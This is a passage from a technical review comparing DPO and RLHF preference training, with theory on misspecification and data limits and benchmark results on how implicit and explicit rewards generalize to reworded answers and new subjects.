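In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ. AuxDPO can then match the true rewards exactly, with βθ = −0.5:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
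|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| δ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 0 |

AuxDPO reaches this solution from any mix of pairs that includes at least two of the three possible comparisons, so its result no longer depends on the counts. The solution is closer to RLHF's when β is larger. When β is 10, θ is −0.050 with AuxDPO and −0.053 with RLHF. When β is 1, the values are −0.5 and −1.0. The guarantee for AuxDPO assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

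Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the better of two responses, both on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It answered 25.4 percent of the questions correctly before preference training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO.

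AuxDPO's advantage was also clear in experiments that trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, as one would expect if the policy's limits cause the problem. But the experiments didn't compare either method with RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap that the theory describes.

### Whether the policy or the reward model is more limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods more generally, allowing the policy, the reward model or both to be misspecified. It again assumes unlimited data and exact training, and measures success as average true reward minus the KL penalty.

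Its main example amounts to the same policy with one parameter, θ, but responses 1 and 2 now both have a reward of 1, while response 3 has a reward of 0. If the data contains equal numbers of each pair, DPO never moves from the reference model, however bad response 3 is. Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push θ up, those between 2 and 3 push it down equally hard, and those between 1 and 2 split evenly, which holds θ at 0. RLHF can raise θ until the policy writes response 1 almost every time. The policy then rarely writes response 2, which is just as good, but it also avoids response 3.

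The same restriction can apply to the reward model instead. If the reward model has to score response 3 midway between the other two, it fits the pairs best by giving all three the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum. The results for β = 0.1 are as follows.

| What is restricted | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Only the policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
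| Only the reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The paper proves that this pattern holds generally. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is misspecified, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is misspecified. If both have the same limits, the methods perform equally well. When both are misspecified but one is more flexible, either method can do better. RLHF may not do better even when the reward model is the more flexible one, because the reward model may exaggerate the gap between good and bad responses and push a restricted policy too far.

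These results also help separate the effect of the reward model from that of on-policy data. The paper gives a numerical example with a restricted policy in which online DPO reaches the same poor solution as ordinary DPO, while RLHF finds the best policy available. A separate reward model can therefore provide an advantage that on-policy data doesn't. In another example, where the policy and reward model have the same limits, online DPO beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

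Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agree with the theory. Another model supplied the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when the experimenters froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but trained only the last layers of the reward model, and also when they restricted both the policy and the reward model in these ways. The experimenters chose which networks to restrict, so the results don't show which situation developers usually face.

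Either the reward model or the policy could be the weaker network. Developers have often used a reward model much smaller than the policy, such as one with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion, which could make the reward model weaker. But if the two networks are the same size, the policy has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token based on the quality of the responses that could follow. Those responses depend on the reference model as well as the reward.

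### What limited data add

This difference matters even if both networks could represent the right answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* considers responses of two tokens, described by d features, where only k of the features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model can look for a solution that uses few features. DPO can't benefit from the same search, because the value of a first token also depends on how the reference model is likely to continue, which can involve all d features. With n pairs, and leaving out constants and minor factors, the average squared error in the learned reward gaps is

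for the reward model: at most √(k · log d / n)

for DPO: at least d / n

Suppose d is 10,000, k is 10 and n is 10,000. Then the reward model's error is at most about 0.1, while DPO's is at least 1. This result favors RLHF, but it holds under narrow conditions: both models are linear, the developer already knows how the second token affects the reward, and the reward model's training penalizes solutions that use many features. The advantage is also guaranteed only when n is small enough, because DPO's minimum error, d / n, shrinks faster than the reward model's maximum error as n grows. With these values of d and k, DPO's minimum falls below the reward model's maximum at about 1.1 million pairs, and beyond that the bounds no longer show which method is more accurate.

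In the accompanying experiments, reward models and DPO policies were trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. The explicit reward was more accurate when data were scarce, as the theory predicts.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds for a broader class of tasks. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and that the log probabilities of the policy are a weighted sum of d_P features plus a constant for each prompt. They measure how far each method's average true reward falls short of the best possible, without subtracting a KL penalty. Apart from constants and minor factors, the shortfall is

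for RLHF: β · KL(best policy ‖ reference model) + √(d_R / n)

for DPO: β · KL(best policy ‖ reference model) + d_P / (β · n)

The first term is the performance lost by keeping the policy near the reference model, and it is the same for both methods. The second is the error from limited data, which depends on how complex the reward is for RLHF and how complex the policy is for DPO. A smaller β reduces the first term for both methods but increases DPO's second term. The best compromise for DPO is a β of about √(d_P / n), which makes its second term √(d_P / n). With that choice, RLHF has the advantage if the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

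With a fixed β, the bounds seem to show that DPO overtakes RLHF once there are enough pairs. The table gives the second term for 1,000 features of each kind and a β of 0.1.

| Pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

But this crossover reflects how the bounds were derived, so we shouldn't read it as a forecast. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* points out that if a linear reward model and a policy of this kind use the same features, both methods fit the same weights and need the same amount of data. With the same β, they would normally produce the same policy. The dependence on d_R and d_P is more informative because it matters when the features differ.

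Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that isn't a weighted sum of the features, so even the best linear reward model is wrong by up to ε on some response. They still assume that the policy can represent the optimum. RLHF's bound then grows by 2ε, and collecting more pairs doesn't remove this increase. DPO's extra error can shrink toward zero if the developer lowers β as the data grow. This favors DPO, which agrees with the earlier result for a misspecified reward model.

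### A disputed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs another condition: RLHF's optimal policy must itself give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. For a pair in which A is the preferred response, this requires

log[π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)] + [r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β > 0

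The condition can easily fail. If A's reward is one point higher and β is 0.5, RLHF multiplies the odds of A against B by 7.4. If the reference model writes B 20 times as often as A, the optimal policy still writes B 2.7 times as often. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the condition holds for every pair in the data. They reason that the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy shifts toward A, so DPO pushes the policy past the point where RLHF would stop.

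Their proof doesn't establish this because it treats A as the winner of every comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would choose B 27 percent of the time when A's reward is one point higher, and those choices push the policy back toward B. Averaged over both outcomes, the DPO loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the implicit rewards differ by one point, and it rises to 0.66 when they differ by two. A one-point difference is also RLHF's solution, and this is true whichever response the reference model prefers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid even when their condition fails.

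Their argument does describe the common case of a dataset with only one label per pair, where the DPO loss can keep falling as the gap widens. But this also happens when their condition holds, and the loss of an explicit reward model fitted to the same labels can likewise keep falling as the gap between its scores widens. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either method.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of pairs violated the condition for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β at 0.1. That share depends heavily on the scale of the rewards they used. The average reward gap was only about 0.02, so small that annotators would choose almost at random. The reference model's log probabilities for the two responses typically differed by dozens of points, probably largely because the responses differed in length and wording.

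The same paper also proposes constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires a wider gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, especially when the reference model assigns both a low probability. The paper tests CPO with a reference model made worse by training on rejected responses from 20 percent of the data. On a benchmark of open-ended instructions that corrects for answer length, DPO won 17 percent of comparisons and CPO won 28 percent. This suggests that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference model. It doesn't show that RLHF would recover better, because RLHF's KL penalty also keeps the policy close to that model.

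### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss doesn't determine how often the policy writes responses that nobody judged, so the two methods can give different results even if the policy is completely flexible. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often and β is 1. A is a good answer with a reward of 1.1, B is a vague one with a reward of 0, and C is nonsense with a reward of −3. Annotators compare only A and B, and they choose A 75 percent of the time. The DPO loss is then lowest when A is three times as likely as B, but very different policies can meet this condition.

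| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.56 |
| Mostly nonsense | 3% | 1% | 96% | 0.56 |

No policy has a lower loss than these two. If annotators also compared B with C, they would choose B 95 percent of the time. On those pairs the average loss would be 0.19 for the optimal policy and 4.36 for the other, and only the optimal policy would minimize the total loss.

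Yang and colleagues state the general requirement that, for each prompt, a chain of comparisons must connect all the responses, such as A with B and B with C. With enough annotators for each comparison, the chain determines the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these ratios determine the whole policy. Three responses need only two kinds of comparison, but no dataset could connect all the responses that a language model might write.

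RLHF would produce the second policy only if its reward model scored C about 3.5 points higher than A. With a smaller gap, the KL penalty would keep C less common than it is in that policy. Poor coverage therefore favors RLHF if the reward model doesn't greatly overrate the missing responses.

Good coverage isn't enough to make DPO reliable either. Gopalan and colleagues discuss an argument by Song and others (2024) that DPO needs a limit on how many times more likely any policy can make a response than the reference model does. In their own example, that limit is 3, because the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, yet DPO still reverses a preference. They also note that DPO won't necessarily produce a given policy just because its DPO loss is low. In the table above, the policy that writes mostly nonsense has a low loss, but whether training moves toward it depends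 on how learning about A and B changes the network's probability for C.

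## How well each kind of reward ranks responses on unfamiliar data

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy trained on the same preference pairs may generalize differently. To compare them, researchers measure how often each one's reward ranks the preferred response higher in pairs unlike the training data. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. This accuracy measures how well a reward ranks responses, but it doesn't measure the quality of the responses the trained policy writes.

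### Early results from published models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 published models, some with explicit rewards and some trained with DPO. Four sections of the benchmark cover chat, hard chat questions, safety and reasoning, and a fifth reuses test pairs from older preference datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets |
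|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | Explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling, 34 billion | Explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | Implicit | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |

The DPO models did well on ordinary chat but scored close to chance on the older datasets. Among the 20 best open models, those trained with DPO scored 48 to 56 percent on those datasets, while the explicit reward models scored 71 to 75 percent.

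This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward's form, because the models also differed in base model and training data. Some of the explicit reward models had trained on other pairs from the same older datasets, although the Starling models had not. The scores are also dated, and Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on average on the benchmark's harder successor.

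### The same preference data with both kinds of reward

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences by training both kinds of reward from the same language models on the same pairs. They used Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three chat datasets. GPT-4 chose the better answers in UltraFeedback, and people chose them in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They measured accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

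The table averages their results over the three training sets.

| Model | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

The two kinds of reward were about equally accurate on familiar data, where the explicit reward was ahead in 52 percent of runs. On unfamiliar data, the explicit reward was ahead in over 90 percent of runs, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. The difference is consistent but not large, since the explicit rewards lost about 10 points when the data changed.

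Some results also differ from the average. The small Gemma model trained on Chatbot Arena did slightly better with an implicit reward on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. On RewardBench, the same model's implicit reward averaged 60.1 percent and its explicit reward 56.3 percent. After training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 6 to 7 points higher on RewardBench than the implicit one.

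Lin and colleagues ran two further tests. The first changed the prompts: they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The second changed only the responses: they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 models write new answers and GPT-4 compare them. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests, though they used only the small Gemma model.

They also checked whether a few points of accuracy matter in training. They trained the small Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts. In each round, much like in online DPO, they used a reward to pick the best and worst of the policy's eight responses to each prompt. The two versions differed only in whether they used an explicit reward or the first DPO policy's implicit reward. The table shows how often each resulting model beat GPT-4 on an instruction-following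 benchmark that corrects for answer length.

| Reward that picked the pairs | Before DPO | After the first DPO run | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward roughly tripled the gain from the extra rounds, which is a reason to keep a separate evaluator even when DPO does all the policy training. But the result comes from only one small model, and the table doesn't show how much the win rates would vary between runs.

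### Why exact wording matters more to an implicit reward

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause. Both kinds of reward can start from the same network and minimize the same loss, so the difference must come from how they compute the reward.

A language model turns any text into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, which tends to reflect what the text means. Write h(x, y) for the representation of prompt x followed by response y. An explicit reward model multiplies these numbers by a set of weights u and adds up the results:

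explicit reward = u · h(x, y)

The language model has a separate set of weights for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, it multiplies each set by the representation of the text so far and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. The implicit reward comes from these probabilities.

Razin and colleagues ask how one training step on a pair, with A preferred to B, changes the reward of some other response y to a prompt x′. To keep the mathematics simple, they hold the representations fixed and train only the weights. For an explicit reward, the change is

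η · g · h(x′, y) · [h(x, A) − h(x, B)]

where η is the size of the step and g is the probability that the reward currently gives to the wrong choice. The reward of y rises if its representation is more like A's than B's. The words in y matter only through that representation, so a paraphrase of A should gain too.

For an implicit reward, the change depends on every pairing of a token in y with a token in A, and likewise for B. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the two preceding texts, multiplied by a coefficient. If the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is positive. If they differ, it is

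overlap − P(y's token in A's place) − P(A's token in y's place)

The overlap measures how closely the model's predictions agree at the two places. It is calculated by multiplying each token's probability at one place by its probability at the other, then adding up the products. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 40 percent, "sure" 30 percent, "no" 20 percent and "never" 10 percent at both places. The overlap is then 0.30. If A contains "yes", the coefficient is 0.5 for another "yes", −0.4 for "sure" and −0.2 for "never". Making "yes" more likely lowers the probability of the alternatives, and "sure" loses more than "never" because it was more likely to begin with. B's contribution has the opposite sign and may or may not offset this.

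### A theorem about unseen tokens

The contrast is sharpest when every response is a single token. Suppose annotators preferred "yes" to "no", and each reward is then used to rank "sure" against "never", which weren't in the training data. In the invented example below, the first number of each representation reflects agreement. Training has set the explicit reward's weights to 0.5 and 0 and widened the gap between the implicit rewards of "yes" and "no" by the same amount. The language model starts from the probabilities above, and beta is 1.

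| Response | Representation | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (preferred in training) | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "no" (rejected in training) | −1, 0 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| "sure" (new) | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| "never" (new) | −0.9, 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

The explicit reward ranks the new pair, "sure" and "never", correctly. The implicit reward gives both tokens the same score, because training on "yes" and "no" changes only those two tokens' weights. As "yes" becomes more common, the probabilities of "sure" and "never" fall by the same proportion, so their implicit rewards stay equal.

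Razin and colleagues prove that if the representations stay fixed and the responses are single tokens, an implicit reward's accuracy on responses absent from the training data stays at exactly 50 percent (counting a tie as half), no matter how long it trains. An explicit reward trained on the same pairs can rank new tokens correctly, but only if the new tokens' representations separate good from bad in the same way as those of the training tokens.

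The theorem covers new responses but not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a result by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts under similar conditions if the responses stay the same.

They then tested the idea on longer responses while training the whole network, including its representations. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in four stock phrases, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement in four others. At evaluation, some answers had new wording, such as "My response would be absolutely" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

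| Wording of answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Seen in training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit reward did much worse than guessing on paraphrases. This is possible because of the negative coefficients. Training makes "yes" more likely after a phrase like "the answer is", which makes "absolutely" less likely in similar places. It also makes "no" less likely after "I say", which makes "nope" more likely. In longer answers, different text precedes the preferred and rejected words, so the two effects needn't cancel as they do with single tokens.

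With so few phrases, training put little pressure on the networks to learn anything except the exact words. The result is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect with ordinary preference data.

### New wording and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, and the other used 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased UltraFeedback's test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

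| Test data | Trained on chat, explicit | Trained on chat, implicit | Trained on math, explicit | Trained on math, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
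| RewardBench, math | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit reward led on all three reworded versions, by 11 points on paraphrases and 3 to 5 on translations. It also led by 11 points on UltraFeedback's original test pairs. Razin and colleagues explain that new answers from the same dataset resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words.

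When the subject changed instead of the wording of the answers, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. After training on chat, implicit rewards averaged 72.0 percent accuracy on mathematics and code, compared with 62.1 percent for explicit ones. After training on mathematics, both were close to guessing on chat and code, with averages of 51.7 percent for implicit rewards and 50.5 percent for explicit ones. The implicit reward was still 14 points ahead on code.

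This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that explicit rewards generalize better. Sensitivity to exact tokens doesn't explain it, since mathematics and code also use different tokens from chat. Razin and colleagues leave the cause as an open question.

The two rewards differed most on RewardBench's math pairs. The implicit reward led by 22 points after training on chat, but the explicit reward led by 47 after training on mathematics. Lambert and colleagues report that people wrote the correct solutions in these pairs and a language model wrote the faulty ones. A reward could therefore score well by recognizing human writing without checking the mathematics, so this test is a poor measure of how well either reward judges mathematical correctness.

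Changing the learning rate or beta didn't alter the overall pattern. The gap also remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit rewards on the representations of all the intermediate tokens. So neither the reference model nor the implicit reward's use of tokens before the end of a response seems to be the cause. The researchers also tested a generative reward model, which scores a response by the probability that the language model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. Like the ordinary explicit reward, it generalized to new wording better than the implicit reward did.

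Explicit rewards also produce a larger gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair, relative to the overall spread of scores. This held in every test category, including those where the implicit reward was more accurate. This larger gap can speed up reinforcement learning.

### Ranking answers that the model can't write

Another explanation, from *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is that the implicit reward is less accurate because DPO trains a model to write good answers, which is usually harder than recognizing them.

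Razin and colleagues reply that a policy can rank answers correctly without being able to write them, because the implicit reward measures only how much a response's probability has changed. They prove that a policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). This factor is about 7.4 when δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, so if the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy could still write one only about seven times in a billion.

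The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start, following only existing links. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one such route. The preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected one listed the same points in an order that didn't form one. After training a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks, the researchers tested it on 200 new ones.

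| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes written by the policy | Not applicable | None |

The policy never wrote a valid route in its one attempt at each training and test network, yet its implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one. So the difficulty of writing answers doesn't by itself make an implicit reward inaccurate. That difficulty may still explain why DPO policies write worse answers than RLHF policies.

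*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also argues that DPO needs a larger network to fit its objective, and that learning token by token is inefficient when the vocabulary is large and has many rare tokens. The Hamiltonian test doesn't refute either point, and the second is consistent with Razin and colleagues' account. The paper proposes dropping the step that turns token scores into probabilities, and reports that this improves the implicit reward. That step also makes one token's probability fall when another's rises.

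### Which of Lin and colleagues' changes were changes of wording

If the problem is mostly wording, Lin and colleagues' datasets should show it. Their clearest test uses new Llama 3 answers to the same prompts, which changes the wording and style but keeps the subjects the same. Moving between chat datasets is similar, because much of the difference is in which models wrote the answers. Moving from chat to summaries, or to WebGPT's long answers to questions, also changes the task.

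Lin and colleagues give separate results for each dataset for the small Gemma model. The explicit reward's lead averaged 2.5 points when the training and test data were both general chat, and 1.6 points when the test data were summaries or WebGPT answers. This agrees in direction with Razin and colleagues' account, but the difference is small, and individual results ranged from a lead of 5 points to a deficit of 1. Lin and colleagues' separate test on news summaries agrees less well, because the subject changed and the explicit reward was still ahead. News summaries also differ in wording from summaries of Reddit posts, so the test can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of wording.

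The two papers report opposite results on mathematics and code, though both experiments used UltraFeedback for training and RewardBench's reasoning problems for testing. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the explicit reward scored 83.0 percent and the implicit reward 71.7 percent. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the implicit reward scored higher on both the math and code parts.

Training-set size might be one reason. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, while Razin and colleagues went through 2,000 pairs five times. This difference might also explain why only Razin and colleagues found a large gap on familiar chat data, since in theory an explicit reward can have an advantage when data are scarce. But the experiments also differed in models and beta, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects is therefore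 less certain than its weakness on new wording.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit rewards ranked responses better than explicit ones in another setting. It compared DPO models and explicit reward models from one published series, trained on the same four preference datasets. GPT-4o wrote most of the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers, and each answer comes in a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting. A reward therefore can't do well just by preferring longer answers or those from a stronger model.

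| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward was more accurate in every comparison, by 2 to 5 points, but its accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points when Liu and colleagues left out the reference model and used only the policy's probabilities.

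These pairs test whether a reward can detect an error when style doesn't help or favors the wrong response. Paraphrases test whether it still ranks responses by quality when they are reworded. An implicit reward could do well on the first test and poorly on the second, so these results don't contradict those of Razin and colleagues.

### A test of stated preferences from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether rewards rank responses differently depending on what a user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts, each best answered by a different response. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation for teenagers. A reward that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get 50 percent of pairs right and pick the best response 25 percent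 of the time.

The table gives results for an explicit reward model and a DPO model that share an 8-billion-parameter base, Tulu 3, and for two other explicit reward models.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy on pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3 DPO, 8 billion | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
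| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

In the Tulu comparison, the explicit reward scored 7 points higher on pairs than the implicit reward, which did only slightly better than a reward that ignored the requested style. But the gap between the Skywork and Tulu explicit models was just as large, and RM-Mistral did no better than a fixed style preference would have. Training a separate reward network well mattered at least as much here as having one.

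Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt twice and checked whether each reward still ranked the four responses in the same order. The order stayed the same 56 and 59 percent of the time for the two DPO models they tested, and between 49 and 60 percent of the time for the five explicit reward models in their main comparison, so the implicit rewards were not unusually sensitive to the wording of prompts. This does not contradict Razin and colleagues' results, which concern the wording of responses.

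### What models of this size can show

All the comparisons that share a base model use models with at most 8 billion parameters, except RM-Bench, whose DPO models have 13 billion. Results at this scale are enough to establish that two rewards with the same data and starting point can generalize differently, and to test proposed causes, but not to predict the size of the gap in a model ten times larger.

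The limited evidence on how model size matters is mixed. In Lin and colleagues' results on unfamiliar data, the explicit reward's average lead over the implicit reward was 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma model and 1.4 for the larger one. But the lead was 3.2 points for Mistral, which is about the same size as the larger Gemma. In RewardBench, the Tulu 2 implicit reward scored 47.7 percent on the older datasets with 7 billion parameters and only 52.8 percent with 70 billion, far below the explicit reward models.

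Larger models may have better representations, which would help an explicit reward directly. Training can also change the representations inside a DPO policy, which might offset some of the competition between tokens. Razin and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed representations, so it doesn't account for this effect. Their experiments let the representations change, and the gap on new wording persisted at 8 billion parameters, but nobody has run the same paraphrase test on much larger models.

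## How the trained models perform on unfamiliar data

A DPO policy can rank responses badly and still generate good ones, so its implicit reward's weakness on new wording may or may not carry over to its outputs. Several teams have therefore compared the outputs of DPO and RLHF policies when the subject changes.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

The paper that introduced DPO includes a small test of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues started from one fine-tuned language model and trained it to summarize Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with PPO. They then had both policies summarize news articles. GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary, which gave these win rates:

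| Policy | Reddit posts | News articles | News articles, with slightly more random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO's lead grew from 4 points to 10, even though PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels. But the test compared only one policy of each kind on one new subject. Rafailov and colleagues treated the result as initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO and called for a fuller study.

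Later comparisons were less favorable to DPO. Robert Kirk et al. (2023) had studied how RLHF with PPO generalizes, but didn't test DPO. Two 2024 papers, one by Shusheng Xu et al. and one by Hamish Ivison et al., compared the two methods directly, and PPO did better in both. Xu's group attributed part of the difference to responses that the preference data didn't cover.

### A larger test in 2026

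Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the fullest comparison so far in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then on preferences. They tried five preference methods, including DPO, PPO and GRPO. PPO and GRPO used an explicit reward model fitted to the preference data.

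The switch from Reddit posts to news articles was tested again, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The table gives win rates against reference summaries for the Llama model trained only on Reddit data.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
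| SFT, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |

On news articles, the three policies perform almost equally, with win rates less than 2 points apart. Compared with SFT alone, DPO gained 22 points on news, GRPO 23 and PPO 24. On Reddit posts, DPO gained 30 points, GRPO gained 3 and PPO lost 15. Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the gaps between the two subjects and conclude that DPO and other methods that use fixed data specialize too much in the original subject, and that GRPO avoids this. But the gaps differ because of how well the policies summarize Reddit posts, so PPO's negative gap doesn't show that it generalizes better. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that gap partly to unstable training that made the policy forget what SFT had taught it.

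Before fine-tuning, the model already had a gap of 29 points, almost as large as DPO's. News summaries may be harder for this model, or the news references may be harder to beat. Still, a developer who tested the DPO model only on Reddit posts and saw a win rate of 90 percent would expect far better news summaries than they would get.

The ranking of the methods on news articles also depends on the SFT examples. In every row below, the preference data came only from Reddit.

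| Base model | SFT examples | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reddit | 58.1% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Llama | Reddit and news | 68.5% | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama | News | 56.8% | 63.1% | 60.1% |
| OLMo | Reddit and news | 66.9% | 55.9% | 42.9% |
| OLMo | News | 60.4% | 52.1% | 43.0% |

DPO has the highest win rate on news in three of the five rows, including both for OLMo. It also has the largest gap in all five, so the gap is a poor measure of quality on the new subject. The order of the gaps also varies. When OLMo's SFT examples came only from Reddit, DPO had the smallest gap, at −1.0 points compared with 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO, whereas for Llama it had the largest.

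SFT made a large difference to DPO in particular. When Karouzos and colleagues applied DPO directly to the Llama base model, the resulting model still won 85 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 38 percent on news articles. Doing SFT on Reddit posts first raised the win rate on news articles by 20 points.

### Questions about cooking and requests for violence

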